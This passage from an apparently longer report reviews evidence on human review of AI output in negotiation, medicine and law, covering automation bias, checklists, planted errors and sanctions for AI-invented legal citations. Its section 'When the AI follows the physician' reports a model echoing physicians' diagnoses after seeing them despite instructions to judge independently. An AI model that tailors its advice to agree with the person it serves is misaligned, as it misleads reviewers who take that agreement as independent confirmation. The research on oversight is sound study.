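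People with any of the AI designs covered 3.65 percentage points more of the relevant material than people without AI. The two framework designs added another 2.36 points on average over the plain chatbot, a small gain with a 95 per cent interval from 0.11 to 4.61. The gain was largest for the main conflicts, at 7.91 points, and for the commander's red lines, at 5.75.

It didn't detectably improve how well people identified the risks of a proposed package, and it didn't help them name risks specific to the package they had proposed. This matters for an approval gate because a reviewer needs to know how a proposal could fail as well as what it contains.

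The framework did lead people to ask the AI for fewer summaries and more analysis of the commander's position. But people asked the AI to check, defend, correct or support a claim in only 72 of 2,992 messages (2.4 per cent), and those messages came from only 52 of the 481 people who used the chatbot. A firm that wants people to challenge an AI's analysis therefore can't rely on a good framework to prompt them, and has to make the challenge a separate step.

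The experiment measured how people prepared for a negotiation, but they didn't then negotiate, and the researchers didn't recruit professional negotiators. Of the 1,712 people who began, fewer than half were included in the analysis. Completion rates ranged from 45 to 55 per cent across the designs, so differences in who finished may have affected the comparisons.

### What a checklist leaves out

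Ma and colleagues link the risk result to earlier research on an "unprompted-item blind spot". When a decision aid lists some considerations, people focus on those and may overlook relevant ones it omits. The list seems complete, and working through it takes up time when they might have thought of others.

Their own result is an imperfect test of this. The version that developed during the conversation could record risks, so the framework hadn't left them out altogether. The question about risks was also the ninth of ten, and between 35 and 44 per cent of people in each group ran out of time, so some may have had little time left for it.

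Whether a list of assumptions does more good than harm depends partly on what it omits. Suppose ten assumptions matter and seven are on the firm's template. Without the template, the valuer has a 50 per cent chance of examining each one, so she examines five on average. With it, her chance rises to 80 per cent for the listed assumptions and falls to 20 per cent for the other three, so she examines 6.2 on average. But she is now less likely to examine an omitted assumption, such as that the founder will stay.

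More generally, if *s* is the share of relevant assumptions on the list, *g* the gain in attention to those and *l* the loss for the others, the list increases the number examined when

*s* × *g* > (1 − *s*) × *l*.

The condition counts every assumption equally, so a firm should also ask how much damage omitting one could do. A template works best for routine cases, where the same few assumptions usually decide the outcome, and is less likely to include the decisive assumption in an unusual case. A blank line at the end probably won't be enough, because people reach it when they feel they have finished. The valuer should write her own list before she opens the template, just as she should before she reads the AI's list.

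### Decision-makers who examine an AI's assumptions

A study by Tableau, a data-analysis company, and the Georgia Institute of Technology looked at business decisions. Chang, Srinivasan and Palani (2026), in *Criticality*, first interviewed five professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Three of them had trouble judging AI output because it didn't show its assumptions, uncertainty or alternatives. One asked how an AI had arrived at a range of 34 to 42 per cent, and whether it had invented the figure.

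The researchers then built a system that divides an AI's reasoning into parts, including its goal, assumptions, options and consequences. The user can edit each part before the AI continues. For each assumption, the system searches a report supplied by the user and labels the passages it finds as supporting, neutral or contradictory. It switches off an assumption if it finds contradictory evidence or too little support, and the AI's later reasoning uses only the assumptions that remain on. The user can switch any assumption back on.

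Chang and colleagues asked 13 people to make one decision with this system and another with ChatGPT 5 Pro. Raters who didn't know which system a person had used preferred the written rationales from the new one. This is encouraging, but a rationale with clear parts and linked evidence can read better even if the decision behind it is no better. The new system also differed from ChatGPT in many ways, so the study can't isolate the effect of showing assumptions.

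Switching off weakly supported assumptions could cause problems in a valuation. The system would probably switch off the assumption of 3 per cent growth, because only the seller supports it, but the formula still needs a growth rate. The AI would have to use another figure or leave the choice unstated. It would be safer to keep the assumption on the screen, labelled "unsupported", much as the consent ledger keeps "unknown" separate from "allowed".

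The preferences expressed in the interviews also conflict with what cognitive forcing requires. Four of the five professionals preferred a direct recommendation for improving the reasoning, one preferred questions, and none wanted a provocative challenge. So the system offers an "auto-fix" button that rewrites a weak passage for the user to accept. This saves time but gives the user another AI suggestion to approve.

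### Objections and replies

Requiring a reason can easily turn into form-filling. A reviewer who faces fifty requests may type "looks reasonable" for each one or choose the first assumption on a list. In the writing experiment, people usually examined more steps than they had to, but they had only five tasks and could earn a bonus for good feedback. A firm can reduce the problem by asking for reasons only on decisions that matter and by requiring reasons that another person can check, such as "growth matches the industry's twenty-year average" rather than "growth is reasonable." It can also plant a false assumption in some records and see which reviewers object.

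Reviewers may also write their reasons after they have made up their minds. A valuer who has already decided to sign will probably find a justification, and a reader of the record can't tell whether the justification influenced her decision. It helps if she records her own growth estimate before seeing the AI's, because if the two differ, she has to explain the difference rather than defend the AI's figure.

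Even a reason written after the decision can help with accountability, because it commits the professional to a claim that an auditor can test. People may also be more careful when they expect to answer for a decision. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that people made fewer errors of omission and commission when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. The experiment didn't use assumption records, so it supports holding people accountable but not using any particular form.

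An AI-written record could weaken this effect. In the negotiation experiment, people who used AI felt less ownership of their preparation than people who didn't, and those who used the framework felt less than those who used the plain chatbot. The ownership questions included whether they felt responsible for the content. The person who signs should therefore write at least the entries the decision depends on most herself, even if the AI drafts the rest.

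A longer and tidier record may also increase confidence more than accuracy, as displaying an agent's steps and assumptions together seems to have done. The best response is to require a reason against the conclusion, which seems less likely to produce false confidence than another reason for it. Premortems do lower confidence.

Stating reasons takes time, and using AI doesn't necessarily offset it. None of the AI designs in the negotiation experiment reduced the effort people reported, and people found the completed analysis more demanding than the one that developed step by step. In the payments example, where each point of catch rate saves 0.50, a written reason that costs 2 in staff time must raise the rate by at least four points to cover its cost, and by more if it leads to extra false rejections. If the payment could lose 50,000 instead of 5,000, a rise of less than half a point would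 cover the staff time.

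## What the evidence from medicine shows

Doctors worked under sign-off rules long before anyone supervised AI agents. Hospitals also record deaths and missed cancers, so researchers can sometimes check both whether staff followed a control and whether it helped patients. However, most experiments with AI advice use written or recorded cases, where the decisions can't harm patients.

### Surgical checklists

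The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation, which the team confirms aloud. It works as a gate only if the surgeon can't make the first cut until the team has finished the checks that come before it.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients at eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, before and after the hospitals adopted the checklist. Deaths within 30 days fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent and complications from 11 to 7 per cent, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *What’s New in the Patient Safety World*. Hospitals around the world soon adopted checklists.

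Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, made a similar comparison in 101 hospitals after a policy encouraged every hospital in the province to use a checklist. They compared three months before with three months after, each with more than 100,000 procedures. NEJM Journal Watch reports a death rate of 0.71 per cent beforehand and no significant change afterwards. The complication rate barely changed, from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent.

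The Ontario study was large enough to rule out an effect as big as the one in the eight hospitals. At a death rate of 0.71 per cent, about 710 patients would die in 100,000 procedures, and a reduction as large as in the earlier study would have prevented about 330 of those deaths. Chance alone would rarely change the count by more than about 75. A reduction of a tenth, or about 71 deaths, falls within that range, so the study could easily have missed it, though it would still be worth having from such a cheap measure.

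One explanation for the difference is that staff at the Ontario hospitals filled in the checklist without using it as intended. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, who wrote an editorial published alongside the study, doubted the hospitals' own compliance figures, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. A nurse can tick 19 boxes without anyone else in the room listening. Three months may also be too short for a team to change how it works.

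Another explanation is that the original study overstated the checklist's effect. Haynes and colleagues had no comparison group, so anything else that improved in those hospitals during the year would count as an effect of the checklist. Their patients also started with more complications than Ontario's, which left more room for improvement.

The checklist may also have worked indirectly. Patient Safety Solutions notes that results improved in the eight hospitals even though teams didn't complete every item, and describes a debate over whether the checklist or a change in culture was responsible. If results improved because junior nurses became willing to stop senior surgeons, the gain came from their freedom to refuse, which a hospital can't create just by introducing a form.

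Critics objected strongly to the Ontario study's methods in a reply published by Longwoods, and feared that the study would harm patients by discouraging use of the checklist. Some of them had helped to introduce the checklist across Canada, so they knew the programme well but also had a stake in its success. Neither study watched what teams did during each operation. A firm that introduces an approval gate should therefore observe some reviews directly instead of relying on completed forms.

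### Alerts that the prescriber can override

A medication alert reverses the usual roles at an approval gate. The doctor proposes a prescription, the software warns of a possible problem, and the doctor decides whether to continue. Most such alerts aren't approval gates in the strict sense, because the doctor who wrote the prescription can also dismiss the alert.

Hospitals can easily count how often prescribers override alerts, but a high override rate is as ambiguous as a high approval rate for an AI agent's requests. To find out whether the overrides were mistakes, an expert has to check a sample of them against the patients' records.

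Some alerts deserve little attention. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites an independent test of a sepsis warning system already used in hospitals. The system's area under the curve was 0.63, which means that if we pick one patient who develops sepsis and one who doesn't, it gives the higher score to the one who does 63 per cent of the time. Chance would give 50 per cent. A doctor who often ignored the system's warnings may be careless, or may have learned that they were unreliable.

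Removing alerts can also let more errors through, since correct alerts substantially reduced errors in the prescribing experiment. The sensible response is to remove alerts that rarely change a correct decision and keep an approval gate for the few prescriptions that could kill. A pharmacist or another doctor should have to release those orders, because the prescriber has already judged them safe.

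### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Most medical AI works the other way round, with the software proposing and the doctor deciding. Dratsch and colleagues tested what happens when the proposal is wrong, in an experiment that Sánchez includes among the main studies in his review. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves, and 12 of the 40 were wrong.

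The last column of the table follows from the other two. It shows how often the AI would have to be wrong before the radiologists' ratings were better on average than the AI's.

| Readers | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong | AI error rate at which review starts to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 51% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28% |

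Inexperienced readers corrected about 20 per cent of the AI's wrong suggestions and replaced about 20 per cent of its right ones with a wrong rating. At these rates, their review would improve accuracy only if more than half of the suggestions were wrong. In this experiment 30 per cent were wrong, so their review lowered accuracy from the AI's 70 per cent to about 62 per cent. Very experienced readers reached about 71 per cent.

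This calculation weights all mistakes equally. A missed cancer does much more harm than an unnecessary second scan, so a hospital might accept a lower average from readers who catch more of the dangerous errors. The published averages don't separate the two kinds of mistake.

The experiment also included no ratings made without suggestions, so it can't show how much worse readers did than they would have alone. A real AI tool that was wrong 30 per cent of the time would probably not stay in use for long. Readers may catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer, although a radiologist with a real patient may look harder than a volunteer in an experiment.

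Experience mattered here because it helps a reader recognise an error, and the argument for a gate assumes that reviewers can do this. Choosing a senior reviewer improves a gate but doesn't make it reliable, because even very experienced readers ended up with the wrong rating more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, found a similar pattern with software that marks signs of autism in a child's records and suggests a diagnosis. When the software was wrong, trainees made the right decision 0 per cent of the time and fully trained clinicians 67 per cent. The published figures imply that these percentages come from only ten decisions, in which trainees got none of four right and trained clinicians got four of six.

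In the same study, clinicians were right 57 per cent of the time with the software and 67 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. They felt somewhat more confident with it, and their confidence was high whether the software was right or wrong. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor guide to which approvals need a second look.

### Physicians and wrong advice from a language model

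A wrong rating on a mammogram is a single label, but a language model can give plausible reasons for a wrong diagnosis. Qazi, Ali and colleagues set out the protocol for a randomised trial of this problem in *Trust or Verify* (2025) and published the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o available alongside the usual resources. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half the physicians and planted errors in three of the six for the others. Three graders scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in.

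| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Right leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The effect on the faulty cases was probably larger than these averages, because half the cases in the second group had sound advice. If both groups did equally well on the cases with sound advice, the loss on the faulty cases averaged about 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the leading diagnosis. The averages also include physicians who never looked at the advice. About 70 per cent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

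Both groups had AI advice, so the trial measures the difference between sound and faulty advice. Some of that gap may come from sound advice helping, and some from faulty advice doing harm. Suppose a physician would diagnose a case correctly 70 per cent of the time alone, 90 per cent with sound advice and 60 per cent with faulty advice. The gap would be 30 points, but faulty advice would have lowered accuracy by only 10 points compared with no AI. A third group without AI would have shown how much of the gap was harm.

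The trial shows that physicians who had taken a 20-hour course were still open to errors, even though they had time to check the advice and nobody required them to follow it. It doesn't show that the course was useless, because everyone in the trial had taken it and untrained physicians might have done even worse.

### Warning lights on advice

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a later trial that tested whether a warning could help. In the trial, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three of the cases again contained planted errors. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The rest also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a green, amber or red light. Each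 rating was the average of ratings from three language models made by different developers.

Physicians with these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent interval 1.4 to 13.9). Few other randomised results show that changing the display made professionals better at handling wrong AI advice. The warning combined a light with a general accuracy figure, so the trial can't show which one helped. The light seems the more likely cause, because a physician can't tell from a general accuracy figure which case to doubt.

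The light may work less well in practice than it did in the study, because the researchers planted the errors in ChatGPT's advice and the other three models had no particular reason to share them. Real errors often come from a misleading case or a gap in what all the models learned. If all four models make the same mistake, the light turns green beside a wrong diagnosis, just as the web agent's display put green ticks next to false claims. A hospital should therefore test such a light on mistakes the model makes on its own.

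A firm could try the same idea outside medicine by having other AI models rate each assumption in a valuation. A low rating would be more informative than a high one, because it would give the valuer a specific assumption to investigate.

### AI as a first or second opinion

The mixed results outside medicine leave open whether pre-commitment protects a reviewer. Doraiswamy and Benioff recommend it for radiologists. In a test they describe at Duke University, a tool that looks for swelling and tiny bleeds in brain scans helped experts find subtle spots but also raised false alarms. The researchers concluded that radiologists should read the scan carefully before using the tool. This is a reasonable inference from the false alarms, but Doraiswamy and Benioff don't report a comparison between reading the scan first and using the tool first.

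Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) did compare them, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They started from a puzzling result in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74, but the model alone scored 92. Everett and colleagues suspected that physicians needed a better way of working with the model.

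In one study, 70 physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases using a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. In one group, physicians read the AI's analysis before answering. In the other, they answered first, pasted the case and their answer into the system, and then kept or revised the answer. The system also produced a table listing each diagnosis, who had suggested it, and the evidence for and against it.

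| | AI first | Physician first |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 27 | 43 |
| Average score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 s | 688 s |

The group that saw the AI first scored 3.0 points higher overall, with an interval from 1.7 points in favour of answering first to 7.6 in favour of seeing the AI first. On the final diagnosis and the next steps for the patient, that group scored 8.9 points higher, with an interval from 1.1 to 16. The trial therefore showed no sign that answering first improved decisions, and answering first may have worsened the diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient.

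This trial shows which order works better on average when the AI's advice is good, but it doesn't settle whether answering first protects against wrong advice, which is when a gate matters most. The AI alone averaged 87 per cent, so a physician who copied its answers would have done about as well as the better group. When advice is that good, anything that makes people rely on it more tends to raise their scores. Everett and colleagues planted no errors in the advice and didn't report separately on cases where the AI was wrong.

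Physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis still changed their minds often. They initially scored 75 per cent. After they saw the analysis, their score for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (8 per cent of cases). Some of the improvement may have come from reviewing the case a second time, since no group did that without AI. Fourteen of the 43 physicians pasted the case into the system but didn't discuss it further, and all 14 still revised something.

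### When the AI follows the physician

Having the physician answer first also affected the AI. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, quotes instructions telling the model to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer, but the model didn't do so reliably.

To measure this, the researchers checked how often, across 58 cases, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three that a physician had proposed for the same case. This happened in 1 of 29 cases (3 per cent) when the AI hadn't seen the physician's answer and in 14 of 29 (48 per cent) when it had. A gap that large would almost never arise by chance. For recommended next steps, complete overlap rose from 24 to 52 per cent.

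A physician may take an AI's agreement with her diagnosis as confirmation, but that agreement can be weaker evidence if the AI has read her answer first. In an invented example, her diagnosis is right 75 per cent of the time. An AI that has not seen her answer agrees with 90 per cent of her right diagnoses and 20 per cent of her wrong ones, so its agreement reduces the chance that she is wrong from 25 to about 7 per cent. An AI that has read her answer agrees with 95 per cent of her right diagnoses and 60 per cent of her wrong ones, so its agreement reduces that chance only to about 17 per cent. She would see the same reassuring message in both cases.

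The simple remedy is for the software to send the case to the AI in a session that doesn't include the physician's answer, store the result, and compare the two only when both exist. Telling the AI to ignore the physician's answer isn't enough, because the model has already received it. Likewise, a valuer who asks an AI for a second opinion on growth should leave her own estimate out of the prompt.

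With that change, the physician and the AI would each make a first judgement without seeing the other's, which happened in neither version of the trial. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first had no independent judgement to compare with it, and those who answered first influenced the AI's opinion.

### Physicians who revise their answers

A physician who anchors on their own first answer could also refuse good advice. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, found little sign of this. Fifty physicians watched an actor play a patient with chest symptoms and answered four multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they received or asked for advice from GPT-4 and could change their choice.

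Average accuracy rose from 47 to 65 per cent among physicians who saw a white male patient and from 63 to 80 per cent among those who saw a Black female patient. The researchers randomly assigned which patient each physician saw, but every physician received the AI's advice, so the trial has no comparison group that reconsidered its answers without that advice. The AI had an advantage because it received a written description of the heart trace, while the physicians had to read the trace themselves.

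The results depend heavily on the advice, as the question about where to send the patient shows. Only 12 per cent of physicians initially chose the right answer, a full dose of aspirin and referral to the emergency department. Another 62 per cent chose a stress test within two or three days. GPT-4's advice, which the researchers prepared in 2023, recommended the emergency department, and this question accounted for many of the gains.

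When the researchers repeated the prompts in May 2024, the model sometimes recommended the stress test instead. A physician who had already chosen the stress test would have received a second opinion that confirmed her mistake. Being willing to revise, which helped physicians in the trial, would not have helped her, and it might have led a colleague with the right answer to change it. A hospital that relies on such advice should repeat its tests whenever the model changes.

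Some tools give advice before the physician can form an independent judgement. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised simulation in which a voice-based assistant made suggestions while the physician was still questioning the patient. The researchers report a sign of overreliance. Advice at that stage can also influence which questions the physician asks, so the evidence a later reviewer would need to catch a wrong diagnosis may never be collected.

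### AI in routine care

Sweden's MASAI trial gives the best evidence on review in actual patient care. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by two radiologists, as is standard. Sánchez reports that radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and did 44 per cent less reading. Many scans must therefore have gone without a second human reader.

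Cancers that appear between screening rounds are the closest measure in this evidence of errors that got past the gate, although some develop too late to have been visible at screening. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with double reading. The confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true rate with AI support could be about a third lower or nearly a fifth higher than with double reading. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5 per cent in both groups.

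These results count against the idea that a second human reviewer always adds safety. They don't show that radiologists catch the AI's mistakes, because a system can find more cancers overall even if its readers miss most of the cancers the AI misses. Sánchez also cites an eye-tracking study in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI had overlooked a cancer. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or the number of harmless tumours treated.

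In colonoscopy, where a doctor searches the bowel with a camera, software can mark possible growths on the screen. In a randomised trial with 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 54.8 per cent of patients with the software and 40.4 per cent without it. As with mammography, the software helps people notice something, and here the doctor can inspect the spot at once.

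Regular use of AI may weaken doctors' own skills. In another study of colonoscopy, doctors working without AI found an adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before their hospitals began to use AI routinely, and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. This fits Bainbridge's warning that people lose skills they no longer practise. The study measured performance, whereas most evidence on agents relies on interviews. But it compared two periods instead of randomised groups, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the drop.

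A more reassuring result comes from *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics. Some patients used a chatbot before seeing a specialist. To check whether the specialists had simply adopted the AI's assessments, the researchers tested whether a classifier could tell these specialists' notes from those of colleagues whose patients hadn't used the chatbot. The classifier did little better than guessing, and the notes didn't differ significantly on diagnosis, tests or treatment.

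The researchers overstate their case when they call this compelling evidence that specialists didn't copy the AI. Notes would also look alike if the AI usually suggested what the specialist would have written anyway, or if specialists barely read its report. To find out whether specialists were exercising judgement, the researchers would need to look at cases where the report was wrong.

### What each study tested

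The medical evidence is easy to misapply because studies with similar headlines tested different variables. For example, a hospital can't learn whether mandatory sign-off works from a trial in which everyone was free to ignore the AI.

| Study | What the researchers compared | What the result concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues, Urbach and colleagues | Hospitals before and after adopting a checklist | A gate, but without AI |
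| MASAI | AI-supported reading and double reading | Who reviews at a gate |
| Everett and colleagues | AI before or after the physician's answer | The order of work |
| Goh and colleagues | Answers before and after AI advice | Willingness to revise |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Right and wrong suggestions | The reviewer's ability to detect errors |
| Qazi and colleagues | Sound and faulty advice | The reviewer's ability to detect errors |
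| Qazi and colleagues, later trial | Faulty advice with and without warnings | Help in detecting errors |

None of these studies randomly assigned doctors to work under a rule that someone must approve the AI's work before it takes effect. The experiments with wrong advice are still relevant, because a doctor who can't recognise an error when she is free to ignore the advice is unlikely to recognise it just because she has to sign. Having to sign might make her check more carefully, since people made fewer errors when they were accountable for their accuracy, but none of these trials tested that.

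Researchers could test a gate and the order of work together by planting errors in AI advice, requiring a signature from half the doctors, and having some doctors in each half answer before they see the advice. They would need about 80 errors in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 40 per cent in the share of errors caught, if each error gave an independent result.

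If half the cases contain errors, each group needs only 160 cases to include 80 errors, which explains why experiments use such high error rates. At a more realistic rate of one error in 100 cases, each group would need about 8,000. Large screening programmes handle that many, as MASAI did, but researchers would have to remove any planted errors that the doctors missed.

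## What the evidence from law, government and finance shows

Unlike the doctors in the medical trials, lawyers must sign for their work before it takes effect, and many officials, insurance doctors and bankers must approve a computer's output. Their experience tests the fourth premise of the argument for an approval gate, that the reviewer is free to refuse. It also gives some idea of what a signature is worth when nobody has checked the work.

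### The lawyer's signature

The signature required by Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure is an approval gate in the strict sense. A lawyer, or a party without one, must sign every written motion, and the court must strike an unsigned motion unless somebody promptly signs it. By signing, the lawyer certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and believes her arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious case for changing it.

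In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a lawyer for a passenger suing an airline used ChatGPT for research, and it invented several court decisions. He wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague signed the filing. Judge Castel found that the colleague hadn't read any of the cited cases. He also found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly because they misled the court once the problem came to light, and imposed a $5,000 penalty.

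Four of the five premises held in this case. The citations were on the page, a search of any legal database would have exposed them, the colleague could have refused to sign, and a refusal would have kept the filing out of court. The fifth failed because he didn't check the citations, and a reviewer who finds no problem has no reason to refuse.

According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), one of the invented decisions later passed another check when the two main legal databases added its full text. Judge Castel had attached the decision, marked as not to be cited, to his opinion. The databases also linked the decision's citations, which led to other fake cases. Both removed the text within days.

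### How the check fails

Having several reviewers doesn't help if each expects another to do the checking. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes an Illinois case in which a partner drafted part of a brief with ChatGPT, knowing that other partners would review it. They reviewed it, but the lead lawyer didn't regard checking the cases as part of his final review. The other side found fourteen places where the cited cases did not support the brief. In December 2025 the court fined the firm $50,000 and the partner $10,000. She had published on the dangers of unverified AI, and another court had already sanctioned her for the same fault. A firm can address this problem by writing down which reviewer will open the cited cases.

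Correcting an error that a reviewer has caught can introduce new ones. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana case in which a law clerk found invented quotations in the first draft of a brief. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to fix them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven invented or misrepresented quotations. Like an edited valuation, the corrected brief was a new version that nobody had approved.

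A description of a careful process is poor evidence that anyone followed it. *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) describes a New York lawyer who swore that she manually checked citations against legal databases. The court called this obviously false for the briefs at issue, because such a check would have exposed the fake citations at once. A record that lists each citation with the passage that supports it would be much harder to produce without checking the citations.

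A spot check can show that a draft is thoroughly unreliable, but a lawyer who wants to be sure of catching a single invented case has to look up every citation. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark case, *Flycatcher*, in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in a brief did not exist. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. Had he looked up ten of the 60 at random, he would have had about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one fake. If only one of the 60 had been invented, the chance would have been 17 per cent.

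### Why case counts can't give a catch rate

On 12 October 2026, a public database kept by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin listed 2,184 cases of invented material worldwide, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the US cases and lawyers for 587. Cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 by that date in 2026.

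These are court decisions, and the number of filings is unknown. One decision may cover several filings, as *Flycatcher* did. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus some in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. The number of decisions also varies by source. In early June 2026, Charlotin listed 1,058 US cases, while the legal databases Lexis and Westlaw had flagged 889 and 797, respectively.

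To calculate a catch rate, we would need to know how many inventions lawyers removed before filing, and no court sees those. Let *N* be the number of drafts with invented citations, *c* the share that lawyers catch, and *d* the chance that someone notices an invention in a filing and a court writes about it. The number of reported cases is then

*N* × (1 − *c*) × *d*.

The 2026 figure of 360 cases could result from 4,000 faulty drafts, if lawyers caught 90 per cent of them and courts reported 90 per cent of the rest, or from only 720, if lawyers caught none and courts reported half. The rise since 2023 is also ambiguous, because more lawyers now use AI and more judges and opponents look for fakes.

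A court could estimate how many fabrications reach it by checking a random sample of filings. A firm would have to plant errors deliberately to find out how many fabrications its lawyers catch.

### What courts now require

Courts have mostly enforced lawyers' existing duty to check their authorities instead of banning AI. The federal appeals court in New York held in *Park v. Kim* (2024) that lawyers must read and confirm the authorities they rely on, and the judge in *Flycatcher* wrote that she did not oppose using AI for research. Florida's Supreme Court went further in late May 2026 and amended its rules to require that filings include a verification that the cited authorities exist and the citations are accurate.

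Federal appeals courts differ on whether lawyers should certify their use of AI. The Fifth Circuit considered requiring this but declined. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit imposed a two-year certification requirement on one firm whose lawyers it had fined and suspended. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), managing lawyers should set clear policies, and the amount of checking can depend on the tool and the task. Lawyers still need to check the output of specialised tools, because a 2025 study cited by UNC Law Library found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 per cent in leading legal research products.

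The penalty depends partly on what lawyers do after someone spots a fake case. *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, involved the largest sum in Vaquill's count, about $110,000. The lawyers had deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law those cases were supposed to support, which the court called a coverup. Assumption records carry a similar risk, because a claim that stays after its bad source is deleted becomes a hidden assumption. If the valuer finds that the comparable sale never took place, she also has to remove the figure that rested on it.

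### Green's argument against oversight requirements

A lawyer can look up a case, but an official who reviews an algorithm's prediction about a person often has nothing similar to consult. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies from around the world that call for a person to oversee individual decisions. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, 14 stress human discretion, and 7 require human involvement to be "meaningful". His argument against relying on such policies has five steps:

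1. Governments permit flawed or controversial algorithms on condition that a person oversees each decision.
2. People can't reliably correct the algorithms.
3. The condition therefore leaves the harm in place.
4. It still reassures officials and the public, so governments adopt systems that they should have rejected.
5. It also moves blame from the leaders who chose the system to the staff who operate it.

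Green's example of the first step is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court knew of doubts about the program's accuracy and fairness, and it relied on judges' discretion to deal with them.

Even nominal human involvement can satisfy a ban on "solely" automated decisions. When people do have discretion, they tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases. Judges in several US jurisdictions have overridden recommendations to release defendants so often that detention rates rose. Oversight meant to be "meaningful" can also fail, because explanations can increase trust in wrong answers and automation bias persists after training. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports that people in Spatola's own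 research relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers, and then missed even obvious errors.

One objection to Green's argument is that his evidence comes mainly from predictions, where a reviewer has to improve on a program that agencies adopted because it predicts better than people do. He writes that judging such a prediction is harder than making one, but checking for an invented citation or a payment to the wrong account is much easier than producing the work. Design also matters, as the comparison of four approval screens showed, and Green accepts that better design, such as cognitive forcing, could help. He also cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of his second step, that agencies shouldn't assume people can correct a system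 until someone has tested whether they can.

The third step is most convincing when the system is very inaccurate. Detroit's police chief admitted that the force's facial recognition system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Suppose excellent reviewers reject 90 per cent of the wrong matches and none of the right ones. Of 100 matches, they approve about 10 wrong ones and 4 right ones, so roughly 70 per cent of the matches they approve are still wrong, and no realistic reviewer could make such a system reliable. Many critics of facial recognition also object to surveillance itself, and accurate review wouldn't answer that objection.

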